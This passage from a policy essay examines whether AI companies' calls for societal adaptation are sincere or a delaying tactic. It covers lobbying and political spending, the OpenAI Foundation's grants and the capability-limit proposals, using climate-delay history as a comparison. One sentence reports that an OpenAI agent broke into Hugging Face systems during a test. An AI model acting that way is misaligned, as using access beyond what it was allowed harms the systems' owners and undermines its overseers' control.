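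Kayser-Bril's best evidence is from 2023. In March, some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in training new models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them paused. Musk started his own AI company that year. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from an industry letter and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

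That sequence doesn't show that the warnings caused the watering-down. The final AI Act, unlike the Commission's first draft, put duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so concern about large future risks seems to have added rules as well. It also helped produce SB 1047 and SB 53 in California. Andreessen Horowitz dismissed such fears as science fiction when it fought SB 1047, which suggests it didn't think they kept regulation away.

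Kayser-Bril also claims, too strongly, that government documents before 2023, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report of October 2016, described the fear that superintelligent machines might leave humans extinct, though it advised that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy. He also thinks the warnings rest more on images from films than on facts. But in July 2026, three months after he wrote, an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

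Kayser-Bril is right that a warning about a distant danger can make people more tolerant of a present one. Altman's October interview could have that effect, because in it he asked the public to accept hacks and scams but not a loss of control. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely saw how well the story worked than planned it together in secret. They can sincerely believe a warning that also serves their interests, just as Tillerson may have believed his reassurance.

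### Political spending

Campaign donations are better evidence of what companies and investors want from legislators than interviews are. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave with his wife, Anna. The committee said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It wants a single national framework for AI instead of differing state laws.

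The committee's first declared target in the 2026 elections was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The committee's network attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a software company that supplies the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of the committee's backers, had co-founded Palantir. The donors can hardly have objected much to the company, so the advertisements look like strategic use of an argument about immigration. They did not discuss whether society would adapt to AI.

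Anthropic funded the opposite side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meanwhile, Meta began its own campaign in state elections, with a budget of $65 million.

Spending on lobbyists is smaller and harder to interpret. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Companies have to disclose the subjects they lobbied on but not the arguments they made, so the filings don't show how often anyone told Congress that society would adapt.

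These donors have different interests:

- Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. They lose money when officials hold up a release, but may gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford or that discourage open models.
- Venture capital firms own shares in many start-ups, most of which build on somebody else's model. They benefit from cheap open models and have more reason than a large laboratory to fear compliance costs.
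- Chip makers sell to nearly everyone, so limits on exports or on large computing clusters hurt them most.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, campaigned against American limits on selling its best products to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls had failed because they encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. His argument did not rely on the claim that anyone would adapt to the consequences.

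### Would the industry trade federal rules for preemption?

Supporters of preemption say that fifty sets of state rules could ruin America's lead in AI. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, a 2026 newsletter essay, argues that if the patchwork were that dangerous, companies would accept serious federal safeguards in return for ending it. Instead, industry advocates spent the first half of 2025 pushing for a moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Many then cheered the December executive order against state laws, and prominent advocates of a national standard attacked even SB 53. The essay concludes that the industry would prefer no rules at all but can tolerate state laws as second best.

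A refusal to trade doesn't necessarily reveal that preference. Suppose state laws cost a company $30 million a year, a federal law with safeguards would cost it $20 million, and preemption without safeguards would cost it nothing. If the company thinks holding out has an even chance of winning preemption without safeguards, and that otherwise the state laws will stay, its expected cost from holding out is $15 million, so it will refuse the trade even though it prefers the federal law to the state laws. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium should have reduced the hope of winning preemption without safeguards, but the executive order probably revived it.

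Privacy law is a better example in the essay, because Congress had a specific bill to consider. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill that would have overridden state privacy laws and limited the data companies could collect. Advertisers, who had asked for a federal law for years, opposed the limits on data. Technology companies objected to letting individuals sue and to exceptions for some state laws. The full House never voted on the bill, and states kept passing privacy laws.

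The essay also cites the investment boom. Venture capitalists put $211 billion into American AI start-ups in 2025, 85% more than the year before, which suggests the industry isn't in distress. But SB 53 only took effect in January 2026, so investment in 2025 is weak evidence of what it costs to comply. A reader who had worked as a lobbyist more usefully asked supporters of the moratorium to name one technology company that a state law had demonstrably held back.

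The essay acknowledges that the industry is not "monolithic", and its conclusion fits some companies much better than others. Anthropic opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for federal rules that would cost the company money. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his principles for legislation, which include audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. The charge is strongest against those who backed the moratorium in 2025, and the federal bills written since give them a chance to answer it.

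### The OpenAI Foundation's money

OpenAI has promised far more money for adaptation than its president and Andreessen Horowitz have put into politics. Most of the money is supposed to come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In March 2026, Taylor, the chair of the foundation's board, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, called the pledge a major development in OpenAI's philanthropy, which had previously been tiny.

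| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All grants by the nonprofit in 2024 | $7.6 million | Granted |
| All grants in 2025 | About $41 million | Awarded to over 200 organisations |
| Four programmes, including AI resilience, from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | $1 billion approved by early December, several hundred million paid |
| Curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | Promised, with no date in Taylor's note |
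| OpenAI's own cyberdefence programme | $1 billion | Committed in September 2026 |

The 2024 figure comes from The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, which called the gap between the nonprofit's record and its ambitions the most striking number in the announcement. The Foundation has since closed much of that gap. It approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

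The OpenAI nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's tax filing. A billion dollars is 0.6% of that. American law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their investments each year, which would be over $8 billion here, but the rule doesn't apply because the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation.

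The percentage is low partly because the money is new. The nonprofit started 2025 with only about $14 million in cash, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) shows that its wealth is in equity and rights to shares rather than cash. An organisation that has just begun hiring would also probably waste a good deal of $8 billion. These are good reasons for a low percentage in 2026, but they will be weaker in a few years.

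A more serious problem is that the $1 billion covers disease research, jobs and community programmes as well as resilience. In *Public Data for Health* (2026), Mahajan and Trefethen announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. Better data on how drugs work may save many lives, but it does little to protect anyone from AI. If a fifth of the $1 billion went to resilience, that $200 million would still exceed the $164 million a year that Fist and colleagues wanted governments to spend on detecting new pathogens and on the federal centre that tests AI models.

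Even the resilience programme is not purely adaptation. Its three initial areas, according to Taylor, are AI's effects on children, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. Biosecurity is adaptation in the ordinary sense, because better outbreak detection helps no matter which AI models exist. Research that makes models safer by default is closer to prevention.

The cyberdefence programme is a clearer case of paying for other people to adapt. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI will start with operators of essential services in the United States, offering them AI tools, training and technical help. These operators usually can't afford to fix their own systems. But some of the $1 billion may consist of OpenAI's products, which cost the company less to supply than a customer would pay and might win it business later. Free access is also worth less to a hospital than the same amount in cash,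 which it could spend on replacing old machines.

Still, this spending is better evidence of sincerity than the oil companies' higher platforms, since OpenAI is paying to protect others. The company also asks for resilience alongside rules. Its public policy agenda lists AI literacy, help for workers and measures against deepfakes under resilience, and has a separate section on the safety and accountability of advanced models (OpenAI, 2026).

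The need will probably outgrow these sums. Dean Ball, who criticised SB 1047 as an independent writer, now works for OpenAI. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay giving his own views, he describes a worldwide rush to repair security flaws that AI systems had found. He expects each new dangerous capability to start another urgent project to use it for good before criminals can use it for harm, and he expects these projects to overlap. If he is right, they will need more money than a single grant programme provides.

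### A proposal to limit AI's capabilities

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Two months later, in November 2026, he suggested industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, as *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. Each laboratory, including OpenAI, would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

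Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight on average (strictly, a geometric average), its perplexity is 8. A better model might average one in six, for a perplexity of 6. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this example would fall from about 2.08 to 1.79.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman said they wanted to keep building smarter AI but also to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would need to have safeguards ready before each increase in capability. This is the opposite of arguing that society should adapt instead, because society would not have to cope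 with a system that nobody had built.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's loss figures, which laboratories rarely share, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. It does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. A company could get around a limit based on loss alone fairly easily, by stopping pretraining just short of the limit and putting the computing power it saved into reinforcement learning.

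The objection is sound, although Pachocki had suggested using other measurements too. It doesn't look like an excuse for delay, since Kaplan shared data that would help others set a limit. Anthropic had already published other figures that could help. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Even so, companies could argue about the right measure for years while they keep training larger models.

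Limits might also benefit the companies that propose them, because an agreement among today's leaders could make it harder for a newcomer to overtake them. But the leaders would reach each limit first, so they would be the first to bear the cost. The proposals are too recent for anyone to know whether any company will stop at a limit when stopping is expensive.

Brockman signed a proposal to limit AI, but he is also one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a committee that campaigns against the sponsors of state AI laws. He may think that states are the wrong bodies to set the limits, which would be consistent with both actions. But a voluntary agreement is easier to abandon than a law, and his support for limits would be more credible if Leading the Future backed candidates who wanted to write them into federal law.

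### How far the comparison with oil companies holds

Parts of a campaign like the oil industry's are on the public record. Investors and executives gave over $100 million to a committee that opposes state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz recommended investing in defence instead of making model developers liable, and LeCun used the history of jets to argue against early rules. Kayser-Bril reports that in a trial in early 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube said the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. This resembles the tobacco companies' defence, but the trial concerned social media, and the experts cast doubt on the harm rather than arguing that people would adapt to it.

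Researchers can also compare oil companies' internal papers with their public statements. No publicly known internal papers show AI executives doubting that society could adapt while telling the public that it would. This is only weak evidence that the executives are candid, since Exxon's research from around 1980 did not become widely known until 2015. For now, the claim that AI companies privately disbelieve their own reassurances is a guess. Several of these companies have publicly said more alarming things about AI than Exxon's researchers wrote about warming in their internal papers.

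The companies are also less united than oil producers and other opponents of emissions limits were in the 1990s through the Global Climate Coalition. In the 2026 elections, Anthropic was funding a campaign for AI safeguards, while OpenAI's president helped fund one against the legislators who had passed them.

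## How to tell sincere advocacy from strategic delay

People usually have to judge a speaker's sincerity from public statements and conduct, because they have no access to private papers. They can do this fairly well, but knowing whether a speaker is sincere doesn't establish whether adaptation will be enough.

### Motive and truth

A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to look for what the speaker has left out, but it doesn't refute what the speaker said. *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* (de Melo-Martín, 2023) gives the example of the American sugar industry, which in the 1960s and 1970s sponsored research blaming fat and cholesterol for heart disease. This drew attention away from sugar, although other scholars dispute parts of the story. The findings about fat were arguably sound, so it would have been a mistake to reject them because of who had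 paid, but checking them alone would not have revealed the neglect of sugar.

Sincere people can also cause delay. In 2020 a researcher published a reply to the catalogue of delay arguments, which three of his past collaborators had helped write, suggesting that an emphasis on adaptation belonged on the list. He thought adaptation was critical, and often easier to achieve than emissions cuts because the risks are local and visible. But he argued that emphasizing it can make people think the danger has passed, and that it competes with emissions cuts for money. Postponing the cuts increases later risks, including some that nobody can predict well enough to prepare for. Experiments have found little sign that talk of adaptation reassures people, but adaptation can compete for money whether or not it does.

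The same reply criticised some climate campaigners. It argued that accepting only a complete transformation of the economy may crowd out smaller steps that are possible now, and that dismissing emissions targets as a delaying tactic may discourage governments from making a start. These campaigners want faster cuts, so any delay they cause is unintended.

Motive still matters when people have to trust a speaker or bargain with one. Suppose legislators offer to postpone a carbon tax for five years in return for $10 billion of flood defences. Someone who sincerely prefers adaptation should welcome the flood defences and help to build them, but someone who only wants to stop the tax will accept the postponement and then try to cut the $10 billion. The legislators therefore need to know which one they are dealing with.

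### Who is speaking, and to whom

Pflieger and De Pryck (2023), in *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay*, objected that a list of delay arguments misleads people who apply it without considering who is speaking. They compared two countries that both say technology will solve climate change. One is delaying, because it produces oil and uses the promise as an excuse to keep investing in it. The other is carrying out a huge programme to replace fossil fuels. They also feared that critics could dismiss any call for fairness or innovation in climate policy as a delaying tactic.

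William Lamb, the catalogue's lead author, called this a fair critique in *A brief history of Discourses of Climate Delay*. He agreed that an appeal to social justice sounds different coming from an oil executive than from a community leader. Lamb and Mattila then wrote six questions for judging intent. Three are about the speaker's interests, conduct and past claims. The other three are whether the speaker makes many delay claims in quick succession, leaves it unclear whether ambitious action is needed, and is communicating professionally, for example in an advertisement.

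These questions work well for a company that praises climate action in public and lobbies against it, but less well for the argument that society should adapt instead. A person who sincerely thinks emissions cuts cost too much will oppose them, will probably have said so before, and won't agree that ambitious cuts are needed, which already makes three "yes" answers. Sincere and strategic speakers both claim to want adaptation, so to tell them apart we need to ask how they treat it.

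### Two readings of the same archive

Access to private papers doesn't necessarily settle the matter, as a dispute over an American report from 1983 shows. In 1980 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, to study the effects of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee. Thomas Schelling, who later sat on the Copenhagen Consensus panel, wrote its chapter on policy and human welfare. The report, *Changing Climate*, expressed deep concern and asked for much more research, but did not recommend immediate changes in energy policy.

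In 2008 Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that scientists had been approaching a consensus for limiting carbon dioxide, and that William Nierenberg had deliberately altered the report's summary to hide this. They said he played down the worries of the committee's physical scientists and favoured its economists because he thought people would easily adapt. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) used the same archive to argue that the summary was the view of the whole committee. Its lead author, Nicolas Nierenberg, is William's son.

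Part of the dispute is about quotations. Oreskes and her co-authors quoted a 1978 memo in which William Nierenberg wrote that carbon dioxide was "not particularly different from others that have been dealt with". Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues print the preceding sentences, in which William complains that brilliant people have worked on climate forecasting for years without any real advance. So he was discussing how hard it was to predict the effects of carbon dioxide, not how harmful those effects would be. Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues also say that a remark William made about adaptability, in a letter from the same year, had nothing to do with carbon dioxide.

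The two sides also disagree about the peer reviews. Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, complained that the draft gave an impression of "let's cool it". Nierenberg and colleagues reply that Oreskes and her co-authors mentioned only this review, out of more than twenty, and that all but two of the outside reviewers thought the draft struck a good balance. The other unhappy reviewer wanted it to be more reassuring. They add that Weinberg had built his career on nuclear power and wanted the committee to promote it. Weinberg could still have been right about the draft's tone despite that interest, and Nierenberg could likewise be right about his own father.

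The rebuttal is more convincing on the charge that Nierenberg overrode his committee. The members met to go over the summary before it went out for review, and the rebuttal found no record of a major dissent. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, told Oreskes that he would never have let the report go forward over an explicit objection. Caution about energy policy was also evidently common at the time. The Environmental Protection Agency published a far more alarming forecast the same week, yet it too found no realistic policy that would delay the warming much. It calculated that even a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would lower the warming expected by 2100 only from about 5°C to 3.5°C, and it recommended more research on adaptation.

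The rebuttal is weaker evidence of what William Nierenberg believed. Perry was remembering events from 24 years earlier, and the draft that the reviewers saw is missing from the archive. Nierenberg wrote in the preface that carbon dioxide was one of the problems too important to ignore "until the fog lifts". But the preface was a public statement, and the dispute is about whether his public statements were candid.

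Whatever he believed, the report helped an administration that didn't want to act. Reagan's officials cited it as proof that the Environmental Protection Agency had exaggerated. Yet the committee was probably sincere, and according to Nierenberg and colleagues, its projections turned out closer to the scientific consensus of 2007 than the agency's did.

### Five tests

The following tests use only public evidence. A critic should choose them before looking at a particular speaker's record, since it is easy to find something suspicious in anyone's.

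| Test | What a sincere advocate of adaptation would do | An innocent reason for failing |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and money | Name the defences, estimate their cost and support paying for them | The speaker prefers private adaptation, or dislikes something else in the bill |
| Changing one's mind | Say what evidence would justify prevention | Nobody has asked |
| Timing | Make the same case when no bill is pending | Journalists only call when there is a bill |
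| Limits | Say what people could not adapt to | A short speech leaves out many qualifications |
| Standard of proof | Demand as much evidence for adaptation as for prevention | People are often honestly overconfident about a favourite idea |

When advocates of adaptation say what would change their minds, the answer is of little use unless it is specific. "If the danger becomes clear" commits them to nothing. In climate policy, they might say that emissions cuts would be justified if flood damage rose above a certain share of national income despite new defences. In AI policy, they might say that governments should restrict a model if it helps novices complete dangerous laboratory work that the novices would otherwise fail.

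Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, describes an extreme case of an uneven standard of proof. An industry researcher fed ladybirds corn genetically modified to kill rootworms, and nearly all of them were dead after eight days. In the next experiment, he stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe. Most cases are milder, such as rejecting a climate model because it can't predict rainfall in one county, then accepting a rough sketch of a sea wall as proof that the county will cope.

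Some of the tests are also easier than others for a strategic speaker to pass. Adding a sentence about the limits of adaptation is easy, and a good press officer will do it as soon as critics start looking for one. Voting for a tax to pay for storm drains is harder. Money is therefore the most informative of the five tests, provided that the speaker controls some or has a vote on it. Professors usually have neither, so they can pass only by setting out what governments should buy and arguing for the budget.

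### How much a clue is worth

A clue is informative if strategic speakers show it much more often than sincere ones do. Suppose we start out thinking a speaker is equally likely to be strategic or sincere. Suppose also that 60% of strategic speakers would oppose public funds for adaptation, compared with 10% of sincere ones, and that 80% of strategic speakers have a financial interest in avoiding prevention, compared with 40% of sincere ones. These percentages are invented, but the calculation works the same way with better estimates.

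| What we learn about the speaker | Strategic speakers | Sincere speakers | Odds of strategic use | Probability of strategic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes adaptation funds | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Does not oppose them | 40% | 90% | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Has a financial interest | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Has no financial interest | 20% | 60% | 1 to 3 | 25% |

If the odds of strategic delay start even, the new odds equal the ratio of the two percentages. Opposing adaptation funds is strong evidence of delay because few people who want sea walls vote against them. A financial interest is weaker evidence because many sincere people have one too. Career oil engineers, for example, tend to know a lot about energy and believe in their work. With these figures, having no financial interest is slightly more informative than having one, because it divides the odds by three, while having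 one doubles them.

The clues can be multiplied together only if they are independent within each group, and these probably overlap. A coal company dislikes taxes, so it may oppose both a carbon tax and a tax for flood defences even if its managers believe that people will adapt. If the clues were independent, a speaker who opposes adaptation funds and has a financial interest would be strategic at odds of 12 to 1. Suppose instead that among speakers with a financial interest, 65% of the strategic ones and 20% of the sincere ones oppose adaptation funds. The combined odds are then 2 × 65/20, or 6.5 to 1, hardly higher than the odds for a speaker known only to oppose the funds.

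Lamb and Mattila suggest considering how many of their six questions get a "yes", but the answers can overlap. An oil company lobbyist has a material interest, communicates professionally and has probably made similar claims before, all because of one job. Three "yes" answers from a lobbyist are therefore much weaker evidence than three unrelated ones. Lamb and Mattila do say that judging intent is subjective and imprecise.

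### Tillerson, Lomborg, Andreessen Horowitz, and Narayanan and Kapoor

Rex Tillerson's timing suggests sincerity. He told audiences in 2012 and at later shareholder meetings that people would adapt, after the main climate bill of that period had failed in the Senate, and he made similar remarks to Exxon's board. But he applied a double standard of proof. He thought climate models were too weak to show how serious the damage would be, yet he was sure that engineers could manage it. He called for more work on adaptation but named few measures and no budget, and he talked much more about humanity's capacity to cope than about its limits. He most likely believed what he said but had never examined it as critically as he examined the case against his company's product.

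Bjørn Lomborg is much more specific, naming projects and their prices, although most of them are health and development programmes rather than defences against climate change. His method also implies what would change his mind, since a climate policy with a high enough benefit-cost ratio ought to move up the list. He has made much the same case for two decades, and he agreed in print that the world needs emissions cuts as well as adaptation. However, the format he organised treated policies unevenly, charging the economic cost of a carbon tax against the budget but counting a trade agreement as free. He seems sincere, but people can still reject his rankings because of the fixed budget.

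Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, gives more reason to suspect that it uses the argument strategically. It recommended investment in AI defences while it fought duties on developers, but its business is investing in AI, so it might have wanted those investments anyway. Its allies say that governments should regulate uses of AI, yet it supported a moratorium that would have blocked many state laws on uses. However, its head of AI policy has asked for better-trained prosecutors, and the firm could sincerely want Congress to replace fifty sets of state rules with one. Its response to the current federal bills should be better evidence than any of this.

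Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists, show the strongest signs of sincerity. They list the defences they want, admit that these defences shift costs from developers to everyone else, and say which of their policies might backfire if AI became very hard to control. They have no evident commercial stake. Their weak point is again the standard of proof, because they reject forecasts of catastrophe as unreliable but ask people to depend on governments that they themselves say are bad at building resilience. Almost nobody who reads their work could conclude that they are being strategic. But their sincerity is not evidence that their defences would stop an engineered virus, so readers still have to judge that separately.

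### An early warning about AI

"Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool" (2018) considers whether companies might use doubts about superintelligence the way tobacco companies used doubts about the link between smoking and cancer. It distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicised scepticism, which has another aim, such as avoiding regulation. It also acknowledges that one statement can have both purposes. An executive may believe a claim and repeat it mainly because it is useful, so the words "sincere" and "strategic" should be used carefully.

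The paper found nothing on the scale of the tobacco or oil campaigns. Sceptics mostly wrote in academic journals, and they did not buy advertisements or attack people who disagreed with them. But the paper found hints of other motives. Some AI researchers seemed keen to protect their field from inflated promises, which had brought on severe funding cuts in the 1970s. Mark Zuckerberg had also played down the danger when Facebook was under pressure over fake news, and one commentator suspected that he wanted people to see software as harmless. The paper said this might be just conjecture.

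It predicted that politicised scepticism would become more likely if advanced AI became profitable and governments threatened the profits. Both have since happened, but Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors and executives, mostly argues for a single national framework instead. Someone who followed the tobacco comparison and watched only for denial of AI's risks would have missed most of the campaign.

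### Can anyone reliably spot bad faith?

Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about researchers who dispute a scientific consensus. de Melo-Martín argues that a test for research meant to mislead must be reliable, so that it doesn't condemn good work, and must work early enough to prevent harm. She thinks bad-faith motives fail as a test because motives are separate from the quality of the research and from its consequences. Looking at who profits can also mislead. Miller notes that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who doubt childhood vaccines, are arguing against the interests of drug companies. In those disputes, the companies stood to profit from the side that was right.

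Miller agrees that motives are hard to judge but still thinks people can recognise harmful dissent. He would ask whether its supporters used a legitimate process, whether their standards of evidence are acceptable, and who would suffer if they were wrong. The last question is useful for arguments about adaptation. If Tillerson was wrong, coastal homeowners and poor farmers will suffer much of the harm. If supporters of AI restrictions are wrong, patients may wait longer for a drug. Legislators can debate whether it is fair for these groups to bear the risk without deciding that anybody lied. But Miller's conditions are meant for scientific claims, and a policy can be unfair even if the forecast behind it is correct.

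Even a good test can produce many mistaken accusations when few speakers are strategic. Suppose that only 100 out of 1,000 people who recommend adaptation are strategic, and a critic accuses everyone who opposes adaptation funds. By the table's percentages, the critic would accuse 60 strategic speakers and 90 sincere ones. Three fifths of the accusations would be wrong, although opposing the funds is the strongest clue in the table. The critic would be right much more often among paid lobbyists, where strategic speakers are probably more common, than among farmers at a public meeting.

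Falsely accusing someone of strategic delay can also harm other people. Farmers who hear that their worries about fuel prices are a delaying tactic may stop taking part in the debate, and legislators then lose information they need to write a workable law. Lamb and Mattila warn against using the "delay" label to stifle conversations about such worries, which can strengthen support for climate policy. Critics can also embarrass themselves, as John Quiggin did when he criticised Lomborg over unspent AIDS money and had to publish a correction.

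Nash argues in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, a reply to de Melo-Martín and her co-author Kristen Intemann, that leaving harmful dissent unchallenged can also be dangerous and that relying on public education instead is risky. The argument is most persuasive when the stakes are high and time is short. If a legislature is about to vote on a carbon tax, voters can't wait 30 years for historians to learn from the archives who was sincere.

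Critics can usually describe what a speaker has done without judging whether the speaker is sincere. "The senator says we should adapt, and voted against flood defences four times" is easy to check, and the senator can respond by explaining the votes. "The senator doesn't believe a word of it" is hard to prove, and it moves the argument from floods to the senator's character. Accusing a speaker of using the argument strategically is worthwhile when somebody has to rely on the speaker's word, as in the bargain over the carbon tax, and several unrelated pieces of evidence support the accusation.

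### Testing the advocates of restriction

People who want prevention have interests too. Solar panel makers gain from emissions cuts, and a large AI company may gain from safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Groups that warn about AI depend on donors who are worried about it. If a financial interest only doubles the odds that an oil company is insincere, it shouldn't count for more against Anthropic.

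Supporters of restriction can show that they are sincere by accepting limits on themselves, just as supporters of adaptation can by paying for a sea wall. Anthropic accepted such a limit when it kept its Mythos model from the public, although the decision also advertised how powerful the model was. In 2023 Elon Musk joined a call to pause the training of new models and started an AI company the same year. He might have thought that pausing alone was pointless, but he could have said then what other developers would have to do before he would stop. Climate campaigners fail in the same way when they demand rapid emissions cuts but oppose every wind farm proposed near their homes.

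Supporters of restriction should also be able to say what evidence would persuade them to lift it. For example, someone who wants the government to block unsafe models should name the test results that would allow a model to be sold. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress are fairly good at admitting limits, since they are open about their doubts over slowing the riskiest AI research. They also ask for funding for defences, which someone interested only in stopping AI would have little reason to do.

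Advocates of restriction are probably most tempted to use an uneven standard of proof. They may reject resilience because a single failure could let a pandemic start, yet assume that a ban on releasing a model will work perfectly. Thieves can steal the weights, and a laboratory in another country can train a similar model a few months later. Supporters of a ban who ask what happens if a hospital's defences fail should also be able to explain what happens if the ban fails.
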